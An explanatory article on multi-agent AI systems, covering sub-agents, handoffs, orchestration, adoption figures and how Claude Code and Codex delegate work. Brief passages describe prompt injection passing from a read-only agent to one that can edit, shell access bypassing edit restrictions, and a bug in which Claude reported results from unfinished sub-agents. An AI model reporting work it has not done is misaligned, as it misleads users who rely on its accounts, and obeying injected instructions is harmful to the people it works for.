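# Multi-agent AI deployments: sub-agents, handoffs and orchestration layers

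## What is a multi-agent AI deployment?

A multi-agent AI deployment is a product or company system in real use where several AI agents work on the same job. Coding assistants use helper agents to search a large program while the main agent edits it. Customer-service systems pass a customer from a general agent to one that handles only refunds. Some companies run many specialised agents, with software that assigns the work and collects the results. All of these systems use the same few parts, and their differences are hard to follow without knowing what those parts do.

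### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. It works in pieces of text called tokens. *Context Windows Aren't Memory* gives a rule of thumb that a token is roughly one word, or three to four characters. Providers measure and bill usage in tokens.

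On its own, a model can only write text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, which are ordinary software functions, each with a name and a description of the inputs it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. A conventional program then runs the function and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read. In OpenAI's tutorial *Orchestrating Agents* (2024), a model asked to look up a black boot writes a call to an item-search function, and the program returns an item number. The model has no direct access to the shop's database, so whoever writes the program decides which calls it runs.

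An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and reading the results in a loop. A program sends the conversation to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the program runs it, appends the result and sends everything again. If not, the loop ends and the user gets the reply. An error or a cap on the number of turns can also end the loop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components: the model, the tools and the instructions. The instructions are usually in a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the conversation. For example, the system prompt in OpenAI's 2024 tutorial instructs a support agent to ask what went wrong, propose a fix, and offer a refund only if the customer is still unhappy. OpenAI does not count simple chatbots as agents, because the model in a simple chatbot does not control the steps of the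 work.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program has to send the whole conversation each time. All of it has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, compares the window to a working memory. The model's replies also count towards the limit, so the window gets fuller with every step of a job.

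The context window fills faster than a user might guess. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* goes through a session in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, with illustrative token counts. The system prompt, project notes and other set-up material take up about 7,850 tokens before the user sends a 45-token message asking for a fix to a small login bug. Claude reads four files, which adds 6,900 tokens, then searches the code, makes two edits and runs the tests. When it reports success, the session has used close to 19,700 tokens, about a tenth of a 200,000-token window.

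A long context causes problems even before the window is full. Anthropic points out in *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* that material left in the window slows responses and raises costs. Accuracy and recall also fall as the token count grows, an effect Anthropic calls context rot. Larger windows help more with running out of room than with these problems. Anthropic now offers million-token windows on many of its models, and Claude Code automatically replaces a long conversation with a summary as it nears the limit, so a full window no longer ends a session, though the summary loses detail.

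### One job, several agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines a multi-agent system as multiple agents working together, each of them a model that uses tools in a loop. The definition doesn't specify what makes one agent distinct from another. Agents can share a model. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent that a user defines in Claude Code runs by default on the same model as the conversation that starts it. Agents can also share a memory. In OpenAI's 2024 tutorial, a sales agent and a refund agent differ only in their system prompts and tools. To switch between them, the program swaps one set for the other, adds a note telling the model to adopt the new persona, and continues the same conversation.

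One could fairly call that a single agent with changing instructions. The usual label is still reasonable, since instructions and tools determine much of what the model can and will do. But under that label, the number of agents in a product is a poor guide to how the product works, because ten agents may be ten isolated workers or one conversation with ten sets of instructions.

Most multi-agent deployments use sub-agents, handoffs or an orchestrated fleet. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts for a bounded task. The first agent gives it instructions in a message called a delegation prompt, and the sub-agent reports back to that agent. A handoff transfers control to a different agent, which then answers the user. In an orchestrated fleet, software called an orchestration layer starts, routes, connects, limits and records many agents. The term orchestrator is used in all three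 for the agent or program that divides a job, assigns the parts and combines the results.

For developers choosing between the first two, OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* starts with who is responsible for the final answer to the user. Most of the remaining differences concern what each agent sees and who can write to whom.

| | Sub-agents | Handoffs | Orchestrated fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers the user? | The agent that started the sub-agents | The agent that last received the conversation | Usually a lead agent or program that combines the results |
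| What does each agent see? | Its delegation prompt and some standing project material, but not the conversation | The conversation so far, under its own instructions and with its own tools | Its own assignment, plus whatever reaches it through shared lists, channels or files |
| Who may send messages to whom? | The starting agent writes to the sub-agent, which reports back | Each agent may transfer control to the agents on its list | Whatever the orchestration layer permits, from no contact between agents to direct messages |

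The last column is the least precise because fleets vary so much. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that Claude Code can run a script that starts dozens to hundreds of agents. The script controls what runs next and holds the intermediate results, and the main conversation gets only the final answer. An agent team is smaller, and its members communicate more. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a version in which a lead and its teammates have separate context windows, share a task list and message each other directly. The user can also message any of them. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) adds two designs for larger groups. In one, agents subscribe to topics and a router delivers the matching messages. In the other, all the agents read from and write to a common store, without a coordinator.

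The other columns also have exceptions. Claude Code has a kind of sub-agent called a fork, which inherits the entire conversation, and named sub-agents can message one another. Developers who use OpenAI's tools can filter the history before a handoff, so the next agent receives less of it than the customer might assume. Many products also mix the forms. It is safer to answer the three questions for each product than to rely on what its maker calls it.

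Suppose a customer tells an online shop that their card was charged twice. The cause is a bug in the checkout page, which resends the payment whenever the bank is slow to reply.

With sub-agents, one support agent handles the whole conversation. It starts one sub-agent to search the payment records and another to search the checkout code, gets a short report from each, refunds the second payment and tells the customer what happened. The sub-agents never see the complaint, only what the support agent wrote about it.

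With handoffs, a triage agent reads the complaint and transfers the customer to a billing agent. The billing agent can see the whole exchange, makes the refund and sends the reply itself. The bug in the checkout page can be fixed only if the list of agents it can hand off to includes one that can deal with software.

In a fleet, the complaint starts several tasks at once. A billing agent issues the refund, a coding agent fixes the checkout page, a testing agent checks the fix, and another agent looks for other customers who were double-charged in the same way. The customer gets one message at the end and may never learn how many agents took part.

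### How the idea reached ordinary products

Researchers built systems of agents that talked to each other well before companies sold them, and the early systems relied heavily on role-play. In CAMEL, which Guohao Li and colleagues released in 2023, one copy of a model played a user who gave instructions and another played the assistant who carried them out. ChatDev, by Chen Qian and colleagues and from the same year, simulated a software company in which language models played the chief executive, programmers and testers, and discussed a request until they had produced a finished program.

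OpenAI's Swarm library, which came with the October 2024 tutorial, implemented the idea in very little code. An agent was a name, a model, some instructions and a list of tools, and a handoff was a function that returned another agent. OpenAI described Swarm as only an example and warned developers against using it in production. The library's description, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, now refers them to the OpenAI Agents SDK, a successor built for production.

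Finished products followed quickly. In 2025 Anthropic described Claude's Research feature, in which a lead agent planned an investigation and started sub-agents to search in parallel, all to answer a single question from the user. By mid-2026 Claude Code could write its own script for coordinating agents on the task at hand, a feature introduced in Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026). Agent teams in Claude Code were still experimental and off by default in October 2026.

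### Why developers divide the work

Developers most readily cite the limited context window as their reason for using sub-agents. In Anthropic's example session, after the login fix, the user asks for research into how the program handles session timeouts. A sub-agent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result, so the main agent's window stays nearly clear. The whole task still uses more text than if the main agent had read the files itself, because the sub-agent first loads about 3,800 tokens of its own instructions, project notes and tool descriptions. Using a sub-agent is worthwhile in long sessions, since everything in the main window goes back to the model at every later step.

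Parallel work saves time. The lead agent in Claude's Research feature starts three to five sub-agents at once, and each sub-agent can use three or more tools at once. Anthropic reports that running both agents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. It is unclear how much of that reduction came from having more agents, because a single agent can also run several tools at once.

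Separate agents can also have different permissions. Claude Code's built-in Explore agent can search and read files but has no tool for editing them, and a shop can give only its billing agent the refund tool. This limits the damage from a misjudgement or from prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows instructions in a web page, file or message. An agent that cannot edit files cannot carry out a hidden instruction to rewrite one, but it may pass the instruction on in its report to an agent that can.

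The fourth reason is cost. When each part of a job has its own agent, each part can also have its own model. OpenAI suggests smaller, faster models for simple jobs such as looking something up or sorting requests by type, and more capable ones for harder decisions such as whether to approve a refund.

Some developers split an agent into several because its instructions have become too complicated for it to follow, or because it keeps choosing the wrong tool. OpenAI has found that the number of tools matters less than how similar they are. Some systems handle more than 15 distinct tools, while others struggle with fewer than 10 that overlap. The first remedy to try is giving the tools clearer names and descriptions, with a second agent added only if that fails.

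Developers can get most of these benefits to some degree with a single agent. For example, a program can summarise that agent's long conversations or block its dangerous tool calls. Extra agents add coordination overhead, meaning the additional tokens, time and errors that come from working together. Each agent also adds its own trace, the stored record of its messages, tool calls and results, so developers have more to inspect. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can, and to add specialists only where doing so materially improves the separation of abilities or policies, or makes the prompts or traces clearer.

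## How widely are multi-agent systems used, and how fast is their use growing?

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of the multi-agent systems in use, so it is hard to say how many developers follow OpenAI's advice to start with one agent. The most detailed figures date from late 2025 and come from companies that sell agents or the software that connects them. They show fast growth on one large business platform, but not what share of organisations had several agents working together, which may have been small. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made sub-agents a standard part of their coding assistants, so many people probably now use several agents without having decided to.

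### What Databricks measured

The most often repeated figure is a 327% rise in the use of multi-agent systems in four months, from Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026). Databricks sells a platform on which companies store data and build AI applications. The report draws on telemetry, meaning automatic records of use, from more than 20,000 customers, including over 60% of the Fortune 500. Telemetry has an advantage over surveys because it records what customers did rather than what managers remember.

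The 327% appears to cover only Supervisor Agent, a feature that sets up an orchestrator over several agents and tools, rather than everything those customers do with agents. Databricks added the feature in July 2025 to Agent Bricks, a set of agent-building tools it had launched in June. The data stop at the end of October. That makes four calendar months, so the baseline seems to be the month the feature launched. Almost any new feature that catches on will grow quickly from its launch month, because its use starts near zero.

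A rise of 327% means that use in October was a little over four times its starting level. Databricks doesn't give the absolute numbers for the start or end of the period. It is also unclear what the figure counts, because Databricks generally defines usage as the number of active customers, but its chart of Agent Bricks counts agents. If the 327% also counts agents, a few customers who built many of them could account for much of the rise. Use was uneven across industries, with technology companies building nearly four times as many multi-agent systems as companies in any other industry.

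Databricks also reports that Supervisor Agent made up 37% of Agent Bricks usage in October 2025, compared with 31% for a tool that turns documents into tables. These percentages cover four kinds of agent within that one product and exclude agents that the same customers built with other software.

Both kinds of figure can be high even when overall use is low. Suppose a software company has 20,000 customers, only 500 of whom use any of its agent-building tools. In July it launches a feature for coordinating agents, and 60 customers try it. In October, 180 customers use it. Use has tripled, and the feature has reached 36% of the customers who use agent-building tools, but only 0.9% of all customers. The real share at Databricks could be far higher, but its published percentages would look much the same either way.

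Some of the press coverage made the figures sound broader than they are. In *Agentic shift* (2026), the news site Techstrong.ai reported Supervisor Agent's share of one product as more than a third of all agent usage. But SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) noted that the data cannot be projected statistically onto enterprises as a whole. Craig Wiley, a senior product director at Databricks, told SiliconANGLE that the company's customer base is large enough to make the figures broadly meaningful. He has a point, since Databricks can see a large and varied group of companies, but all of them had already bought a platform for this sort of work.

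SiliconANGLE made a different mistake, reporting that 19% of the organisations Databricks studied had deployed agents at scale. The figure comes from an MIT Technology Review survey that Databricks cites in its introduction, and it is the share of organisations that had deployed AI agents at all, mostly to a limited extent. Any organisation with a multi-agent system has deployed agents, so at most 19% of those surveyed could have had one.

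Databricks' telemetry also doesn't separate trials from production, where a business relies on a system for real work. Under its definition of usage, a customer testing a supervisor on sample data seems to count the same as one whose complaints department depends on it. Databricks says many organisations have a large gap between experiments and production.

### What managers report

Surveys can reach companies that use many different suppliers, but they depend on how each respondent understands the word "agent".

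For Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027*, the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 1,050 IT leaders online in October and November 2025. All were managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in nine countries. Their organisations used 12 agents on average, and half of these agents worked outside any multi-agent system. This implies an average of about six connected agents per organisation, which is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring multi-agent use directly. However, the average doesn't show how many organisations use connected agents, because a few heavy users could raise it.

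Salesforce defines an agent broadly, as AI that can understand language, reason about goals, make decisions and carry out tasks on its own. One of its examples is a tool that schedules meetings and sends follow-up messages. About 70% of the agents came ready-made or as part of a larger software platform, and the organisations built the other 30% themselves. A respondent using this definition would probably count a coding assistant as one agent, even if it started a hundred sub-agents that day. So the survey may overstate how many organisations have built anything elaborate and also miss most of the sub-agents running inside ordinary products.

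The 67% in Salesforce's title is the projected increase in the number of agents per organisation, from 12 to about 20 within two years, including isolated agents. The number could rise by that much without any new connections between agents. Salesforce sells software for connecting and managing agents from different makers, so it benefits commercially from the finding that half of all agents are disconnected, though the finding may well be true.

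In late 2025, Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed over 500 technical leaders in the United States, at companies ranging from start-ups to large enterprises. Anthropic reports in *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* that 57% of organisations use agents for multi-stage workflows, including 16% that use them for processes spanning several teams or business functions. The share using multi-agent systems could be higher or lower, because the number of stages in a workflow doesn't determine the number of agents. One support agent can read a complaint, look up the payment and issue a refund, while five sub-agents can search for the same fact in parallel in a single stage.

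The surveys are also hard to reconcile. In Salesforce's survey, 83% of organisations reported that most or all of their teams had adopted agents. In Anthropic's, 86% used coding agents to produce code for real products. MIT Technology Review found that only 19% had deployed any agents. Adoption may have risen between surveys, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. Much of it must come from differences in who answered and what they counted as an agent. The technical leaders in Anthropic's sample would naturally count coding assistants, which some other respondents may regard as ordinary software.

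Forecasts are even weaker evidence of present use. Databricks, for example, cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that by 2028 enterprises will create 40% of new production software through "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and AI writes the program. Vibe coding may also involve only one agent. In Anthropic's survey, 39% of organisations expected to develop agents for multi-step processes in 2026, but the survey did not measure how many did.

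### When the features arrived in coding tools

Release dates show when people could first use a feature, though not how many did. Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) dates most of the relevant Claude Code releases to within a week. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) covers the early releases for its coding agent, Codex. In January 2026, Codex became able to start other conversations from within a session and send them messages. These underlying tools were already two months old when ScatterAI's *OpenAI's Codex Now Runs Subagents, Pushing Autonomous Coding Into Multi-Agent Territory* (2026) presented sub-agents in Codex as news in March.

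Two of the Claude Code dates are less certain. An independent guide, *Claude Code Teammates Mode 2026* (2026), dates sub-agents to 2025 but gives no month. Product Compass' *claude shipping calendar*, which reproduces posts by Anthropic staff, dates agent teams to early February 2026.

A project in Claude used to be a folder for chats, files and instructions. In the new version of Claude Projects, a coordinator in the main chat assigns work to threads that run in parallel. This version reached users in stages. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Rebuilds Claude Projects So One Chat Runs Your Work*, reports that the rollout began in Claude Code in September, with some Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic's *Articles* (2026) gives 30 November as the date of the beta for the Team and Enterprise plans. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models got a similar beta feature in autumn 2026, which OpenAI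 (2026) announced in its release notes for GPT-6.1 Sol. It lets the model delegate work to sub-agents within a single request.

| When | Product | What became available | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Code | Sub-agents | *Claude Code Teammates Mode 2026* |
| January 2026 | Codex | Sessions that can start and message other conversations | OpenAI |
| Early February 2026 | Claude Code | Agent teams | Product Compass |
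| 25–29 May 2026 | Claude Code | Scripts, written by Claude, that run dozens to hundreds of sub-agents | Anthropic |
| 8–12 June 2026 | Claude Code | Sub-agents that start their own sub-agents | Anthropic |
| 29 June–3 July 2026 | Claude Code | Sub-agents that run in the background by default | Anthropic |
| 3–7 August 2026 | Claude Code | Messages between a user's separate sessions, on macOS and Linux | Anthropic |
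| September 2026 | Claude Code | Redesigned Projects, for some Pro and Max subscribers | Faisal |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI's interface for developers | Sub-agents within a single request, in beta | OpenAI |
| 30 November 2026 | Claude Team and Enterprise plans | Redesigned Projects, in beta | Anthropic |

Smaller companies were adding the same features. Augment Code, for instance, announced parallel sub-agents in its coding tool on 9 January 2026 (*New: CLI Subagents*).

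Default settings probably affect adoption more than release dates do. Agent teams are off by default, and most software users don't change such settings. But in mid-August Anthropic turned on forks by default in interactive sessions, so Claude can hand a side task to a sub-agent that already has the whole conversation. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a 12 November note about a setting for disabling sub-agent tools, which suggests that Codex also has them on by default.

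According to KIberblick's *Claude Projects* (2026), Anthropic will also begin switching on Projects for eligible Team organisations on 9 December, unless an account owner objects. On Enterprise plans, Projects stay off until an owner enables them. Some companies will therefore get a multi-agent product because nobody declined it. A survey of managers about adoption could easily miss these companies, and a count of accounts with access would include many people who never open the product.

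### Evidence of use in 2026

The makers of multi-agent tools have published very little about how much people use them. The most specific figures come from Cursor, a coding tool whose own version of Projects has a coordinator that can direct thousands of sub-agents. *Introducing Projects*, by Robbins and Lindh, reports that new users merge 30% more pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program) and that people who mainly work through Projects merge six times as many.

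These figures measure output, not how many people use the feature. They are also weak evidence of its effect. Robbins and Lindh don't specify the comparison group or say whether the users are customers or Cursor's own staff. Developers who already produce a lot of code may be the most likely to use Projects. The number of pull requests also depends on how people divide up the work, and one of the main uses Robbins and Lindh describe is splitting a large change into hundreds of small ones.

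There is indirect evidence that some Claude Code users use sub-agents heavily. Until August 2026, a session could start at most 200 sub-agents. Anthropic removed the cap so that long-running sessions could keep starting new ones, according to *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). Presumably some users had been reaching the limit, or Anthropic expected them to, but they could be a tiny minority.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published the share of coding sessions that involve a sub-agent, a figure that would be more informative than any of the surveys. Anthropic could probably calculate it, because a Claude Code command has shown each user how much of their plan's allowance sub-agents use since May 2026, according to Anthropic's digest for that month.

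## How does a coding assistant start and direct sub-agents?

In Claude Code, an agent starts a sub-agent with a tool call, the same way it reads a file or runs a test. The tool is called Agent, and its inputs include the type of sub-agent and the delegation prompt. Other coding tools have adopted the pattern, and in March, Willison (2026) listed sub-agent documentation for Codex, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Visual Studio Code and Cursor. Anthropic documents Claude Code in enough detail to follow one delegation from start to finish.

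### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug that makes an online shop's checkout page charge customers twice. Before editing anything, Claude has to find out how the checkout code communicates with the bank, which could mean reading dozens of files.

Claude first decides whether to delegate, and to which sub-agent. Claude Code comes with some sub-agents. Explore searches code, Plan researches a change before Claude proposes it, and general-purpose can research and edit. Developers can define more by writing a text file for each, with a name, a description and a system prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude chooses by comparing the user's request and the current context with each sub-agent's description. The descriptions take up space in the main agent's context window, but a sub-agent's system prompt loads only when that sub-agent runs.

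The developer's wording of the description therefore matters a lot. Anthropic advises users to state when Claude should use the sub-agent, as well as what the sub-agent can do. For example, "Reviews code for security issues before commits" works better than "security expert". Having many specialist sub-agents also makes automatic delegation less reliable.

Claude then writes the delegation prompt, even when the user has picked the sub-agent by name, so users influence the prompt but don't control it. For the checkout bug, Claude might ask for every place where the code sends a payment to the bank and what happens there when the reply is late, with file names and line numbers. If the developer mentioned earlier that one of the checkout folders is no longer used, and Claude leaves this out of the prompt, the sub-agent will probably search that folder too.

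The sub-agent starts with a fresh context window and runs the usual loop of tool calls and results. It can use most of the main agent's tools unless its definition narrows the list. Claude Code does not give ordinary sub-agents the tool for asking the user a question, so a sub-agent with an ambiguous prompt has to guess, or finish and raise the problem in its report.

A sub-agent without editing tools can still change files if it can run shell commands (text commands to the computer). In July 2026, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gave the example of a researcher that could read files, search them and run shell commands, and wrongly stated that it couldn't edit or write files. Anthropic had corrected this by late November. To make a sub-agent read-only, a developer has to remove its shell access as well, or add a script that checks each command before it runs. Anthropic provides an example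 script for database queries, which blocks commands containing words such as INSERT or DELETE.

When the sub-agent finishes, the main agent receives only its final report. The files the sub-agent read, its tool calls and its reasoning stay in its own context window. Claude Code scans the report for text that imitates system messages before the main agent reads it. If a provider error or usage limit cuts the sub-agent off, the main agent receives a failure notice and any partial findings. Until about the start of July 2026, the main agent could receive the error text as if it were the sub-agent's findings.

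### What a sub-agent knows at the start

Claude Code loads some standing material into a sub-agent's fresh context window, and the amount depends on the type of sub-agent. In the table, CLAUDE.md files are the project's standing instructions to Claude, and skills are packaged instructions for recurring tasks. A fork is a sub-agent that inherits the conversation.

| Material | Most sub-agents | Explore and Plan | Forks |
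|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Their own, plus basic details such as the working folder | Their own, plus the same details | The parent's |
| The task | In the delegation prompt | In the delegation prompt | Added to the conversation |
| Conversation so far, including files Claude has read | No | No | Yes |
| CLAUDE.md files | Yes, unless the definition excludes them | No | Yes |
| Snapshot of recent changes to the code | Yes | No | Yes |
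| Skills | Those the definition lists | None at the start | Those already in the conversation |
| The main agent's automatic memory | No | No | Yes |

The Explore and Plan sub-agents skip the project's instructions in CLAUDE.md to keep research fast and cheap. Anthropic argues that most rules don't need to reach them because the main agent still has the instructions when it reads the results. But some rules do need to reach them. For example, if CLAUDE.md contains a rule to ignore a folder of third-party code, Explore may search that folder anyway unless the delegation prompt repeats the rule.

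In July, Claude Code gave sub-agents a snapshot of the code from the start of the parent session, so it could be hours out of date. Claude Code now takes a new snapshot when each sub-agent starts.

### What the main agent saves and loses

To illustrate the saving, suppose Claude starts three sub-agents to investigate the checkout code, the payment records and the code that connects to the bank. Each sub-agent loads 3,800 tokens of start-up material, the amount in Anthropic's example session, then reads 60,000 tokens and returns a 1,000-token report. The delegation prompts are short enough to leave out.

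| | Main agent reads everything | Three sub-agents read |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text from files | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Start-up material for the sub-agents | 0 | 11,400 |
| Reports, as the sub-agents write them | 0 | 3,000 |
| Reports, as the main agent reads them | 0 | 3,000 |
| **Total tokens** | **180,000** | **197,400** |
| **Growth of the main context** | **180,000** | **3,000** |

The research would take up 90% of the main agent's 200,000-token window if the main agent did it, and 1.5% if the sub-agents did. However, using sub-agents would increase the total amount of text by nearly 10%.

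The table counts each piece of text once, so it leaves out the text that the main agent resends at every step. If the main agent takes 20 more steps after the research, it resends 3.6 million tokens of file contents in the first case and 60,000 tokens of reports in the second. Prompt caching reduces the difference in price, because providers temporarily store text the model has already processed and charge much less for rereading it.

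The drawback is that the main agent receives only what the sub-agents put in their reports. Each report has one token for every 60 that the sub-agent read, and the sub-agent chooses what to include without having seen the conversation. In the checkout case, it might correctly identify the function that resends payments but leave out a comment warning that the refund system uses the same function. The comment is irrelevant to the question in the delegation prompt but important to anyone about to change the function. The main agent is unlikely to detect the omission, since nothing in its context window points to it.

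Precise references make a sub-agent's report easier to check. OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Subagents*, includes an example explorer agent told to cite files and symbols (the names of functions and variables), so the main agent can open just the relevant lines. Longer reports help, but too many detailed ones can fill the main agent's context window again.

Sometimes a sub-agent's missing context is useful. Anthropic recommends sub-agents for unbiased reviews of finished code, because the reviewer hasn't inherited the assumptions behind it. A fresh reviewer should be more likely to catch a mistake that began with a false assumption in the conversation, provided the delegation prompt doesn't repeat that assumption. The review isn't entirely unbiased, though, because the agent that wrote the code usually also writes the reviewer's prompt, and by default both run on the same model, so they may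 well miss the same things.

### Background runs, follow-ups and separate copies

Claude Code can vary this basic pattern in several ways. The simplest variant is the read-only Explore agent. Claude tells it how thorough to be, from quick to very thorough. Explore used to run on Haiku, a small, cheap model, but around the start of July Anthropic switched it to the model used in the main conversation. If that model is Fable, which costs more than Opus, Explore usually runs on Opus instead.

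Sub-agents can run in the foreground, where the main agent waits for them, or in the background, where it keeps working. Background runs are now the default, and the sub-agent's report reaches the main agent as a notification in a later turn. This led to a new kind of error, fixed in mid-July, in which Claude sometimes reported results for a background sub-agent that hadn't finished. Background sub-agents have fewer built-in tools, and their permission requests appear in the main session.

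Normally each delegation creates a new sub-agent, even when Claude picks the same type twice. For a follow-up question, Claude can instead resume an earlier sub-agent by sending it a message. The sub-agent keeps its full history, including the files it read, so Claude could ask the checkout researcher what else uses the payment function. This works best with general-purpose or custom sub-agents, because Explore and Plan can finish without giving Claude the identifier it needs to resume them.

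A resumed sub-agent remains part of one session, but a developer can carry knowledge between sessions by giving a sub-agent persistent memory, which is a folder of notes. Each time the sub-agent starts, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main notes file, whichever comes first. A sub-agent that reviews code could record that the shop wants every payment request to carry a unique number. The developer can keep the notes private or share them with colleagues through the project's version control, which would also spread any mistaken note. Turning on memory also gives the sub-agent tools for writing and editing files, which a developer might not expect when setting up a reviewer that should only read.

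Sub-agents normally work in the same folder as the main agent, so two of them editing one file can conflict. A developer can avoid this by giving a sub-agent a worktree, a separate working copy of the project made with the version-control program Git. Claude Code then blocks commands that would run in the main copy. It deletes the worktree if the sub-agent made no changes, but someone has to merge any changes it did make. According to Anthropic, the worktree starts by default from the project's default branch, not from the current state of the session, so a sub-agent asked to test the new checkout fix could receive code without the fix.

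### Forks, and when not to delegate

A fork avoids most of the problems of a fresh start. It inherits the main agent's conversation, system prompt, tools and model. Like other sub-agents, it returns only its final result.

Forks are cheap to start because the first request can reuse the parent's prompt cache. Anthropic (2026) prices Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, so loading a 100,000-token conversation costs about 2 cents from the cache and 80 cents without it. A fork therefore costs less than a fresh sub-agent that needs the same background. But for a task that needs little background, a fresh sub-agent avoids carrying those 100,000 tokens through every step.

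Anthropic recommends forks for tasks that would take too much explaining, and for trying several approaches from the same starting point. After an hour discussing the checkout bug, for example, the developer could have one fork stop the page from resending payments and another make the server ignore duplicates. Both forks would inherit a record of the options the developer had already ruled out. They would also inherit any misunderstanding in the conversation, so forks are a poor choice for an independent review. A fork's context window also starts out as full as its parent's.

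Users can start a fork with the command /subtask, which was called /fork until mid-July. According to Ishikawa's *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates* (2026), /fork now copies the conversation into an independent background session. Claude can also start forks without being asked. This was already the default in the terminal, and Anthropic extended it to the desktop app, Visual Studio Code and its developer kit on 16 October.

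Much of the time the main agent should do the work itself. Delegation suits tasks that can go ahead without the user and end in a short report. The main conversation is better for small changes, work that needs frequent discussion, and jobs where planning, editing and testing all depend on the same details. Anthropic suggests asking for sub-agents when a task involves exploring ten or more files or at least three independent pieces of work. It gives no measurements to support these numbers, so they are best treated as rules of thumb. In the checkout example, the search across dozens of files suits a sub-agent. The main agent can make the fix directly, since it may be only a few lines in one file.

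### How nesting multiplies sub-agents

A sub-agent can start its own sub-agents, which is useful when its task also divides into parts. For example, a reviewer that finds eight possible bugs can start a separate sub-agent to verify each one. Anthropic introduced nesting in June 2026 and limited it to five levels below the main conversation to prevent runaway nesting. According to its July documentation, users couldn't change the limit (Anthropic, 2026).

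A limit on depth still allows a very large number of agents. Suppose the main agent starts five sub-agents, and each sub-agent at the first two levels also starts five. The first level has 5 sub-agents, the second has 25 and the third has 125, for a total of 155. In general, if each agent starts *b* sub-agents and there are *d* levels, the total is *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ. With five sub-agents per agent and five levels, the total is 3,905.

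Start-up material alone would use 589,000 tokens for the 155 sub-agents, at 3,800 tokens each. The main agent would still receive only five reports, one from each of its direct children. Each of these would summarise five other reports, and each of those would summarise five more. If a sub-agent at the bottom finds the comment about refunds, the comment will reach the main agent only if it is included in three successive summaries.

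A poor choice of model can also affect nested sub-agents, because each runs by default on the model of the sub-agent that started it. If the main agent runs on Opus and starts a reviewer on the cheaper Haiku, the reviewer's own sub-agents will normally run on Haiku too, including any Explore agent.

The fixed five-level limit lasted only about six weeks. In July, Anthropic made several changes in quick succession to restrain delegation:

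- On 16 July, Claude Code gained a limit on the number of sub-agents per session, which Ishikawa describes as a way to prevent runaway loops.
- On 19 July, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), Anthropic instructed Claude not to start sub-agents unless the user asks for them or names a type. A request to be "thorough" was no longer enough.
- On 21 July, as Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates*, reports, Anthropic turned nesting off by default and limited a session to 20 sub-agents at once. The same version fixed a fault in the spending cap, which had not been stopping background sub-agents.

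Anthropic later relaxed some of these restrictions. It removed the per-session limit in August, and by late November it allowed three levels of sub-agents by default. The limit of 20 sub-agents at once remained, but users could change both numbers. Anthropic describes delegation as automatic, so it is unclear how much of the July instruction still applies.

The limit of 20 would stop the tree of 155 from running all at once. The main agent could start its five sub-agents, which would then try to start 25 more between them. By default, the five wait for their children to report, so if waiting agents count as running, only 15 places would be left. Attempts beyond the limit fail with an error that includes an instruction not to retry, and the agent might then do the remaining work itself or leave it out. A long session can still start hundreds of sub-agents in turn, because the limit applies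 only to those running at the same time.

### How Codex differs

In June 2026, OpenAI's Codex started sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked for them because, as OpenAI points out, they use more tokens than a single agent doing comparable work. A user could, for example, ask for separate agents to review security, bugs and unreliable tests. Codex would wait for all of them and return one combined answer.

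Codex had three built-in roles: a general-purpose default, a worker for making changes and an explorer for reading code. Developers could define others in configuration files. By default, Codex could have up to six agent threads open at once, each containing one agent's running conversation, and allowed only one level of sub-agents, so sub-agents couldn't start their own. OpenAI warned that allowing more levels could turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation, increasing cost, delay and the load on the user's computer.

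| | Claude Code, late November 2026 | Codex, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to delegate? | Claude or the user | The user |
| Main built-in types | Explore, Plan, general-purpose | Explorer, worker, default |
| Default limit on agents at once | 20 running sub-agents | 6 open threads |
| Default levels of sub-agents | 3 | 1 |
| How do results return? | Usually as a notification for each sub-agent | Together, once all requested results are ready |

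Codex also had an experimental tool for large batches of similar tasks, which started one worker for each row of a spreadsheet. The user wrote one instruction with column names as placeholders, and Codex filled in the values from each row. If the shop had 40 services that take payments, the tool could assign a worker to check each one for the double-charging bug, with six workers running at a time. Every worker had to report exactly once, in a fixed format if the user specified one, and Codex collected the results in a new spreadsheet. If a worker stopped without reporting, its row showed an error. This made missing work much easier to spot than in a written summary, which might not mention a service that nobody checked.

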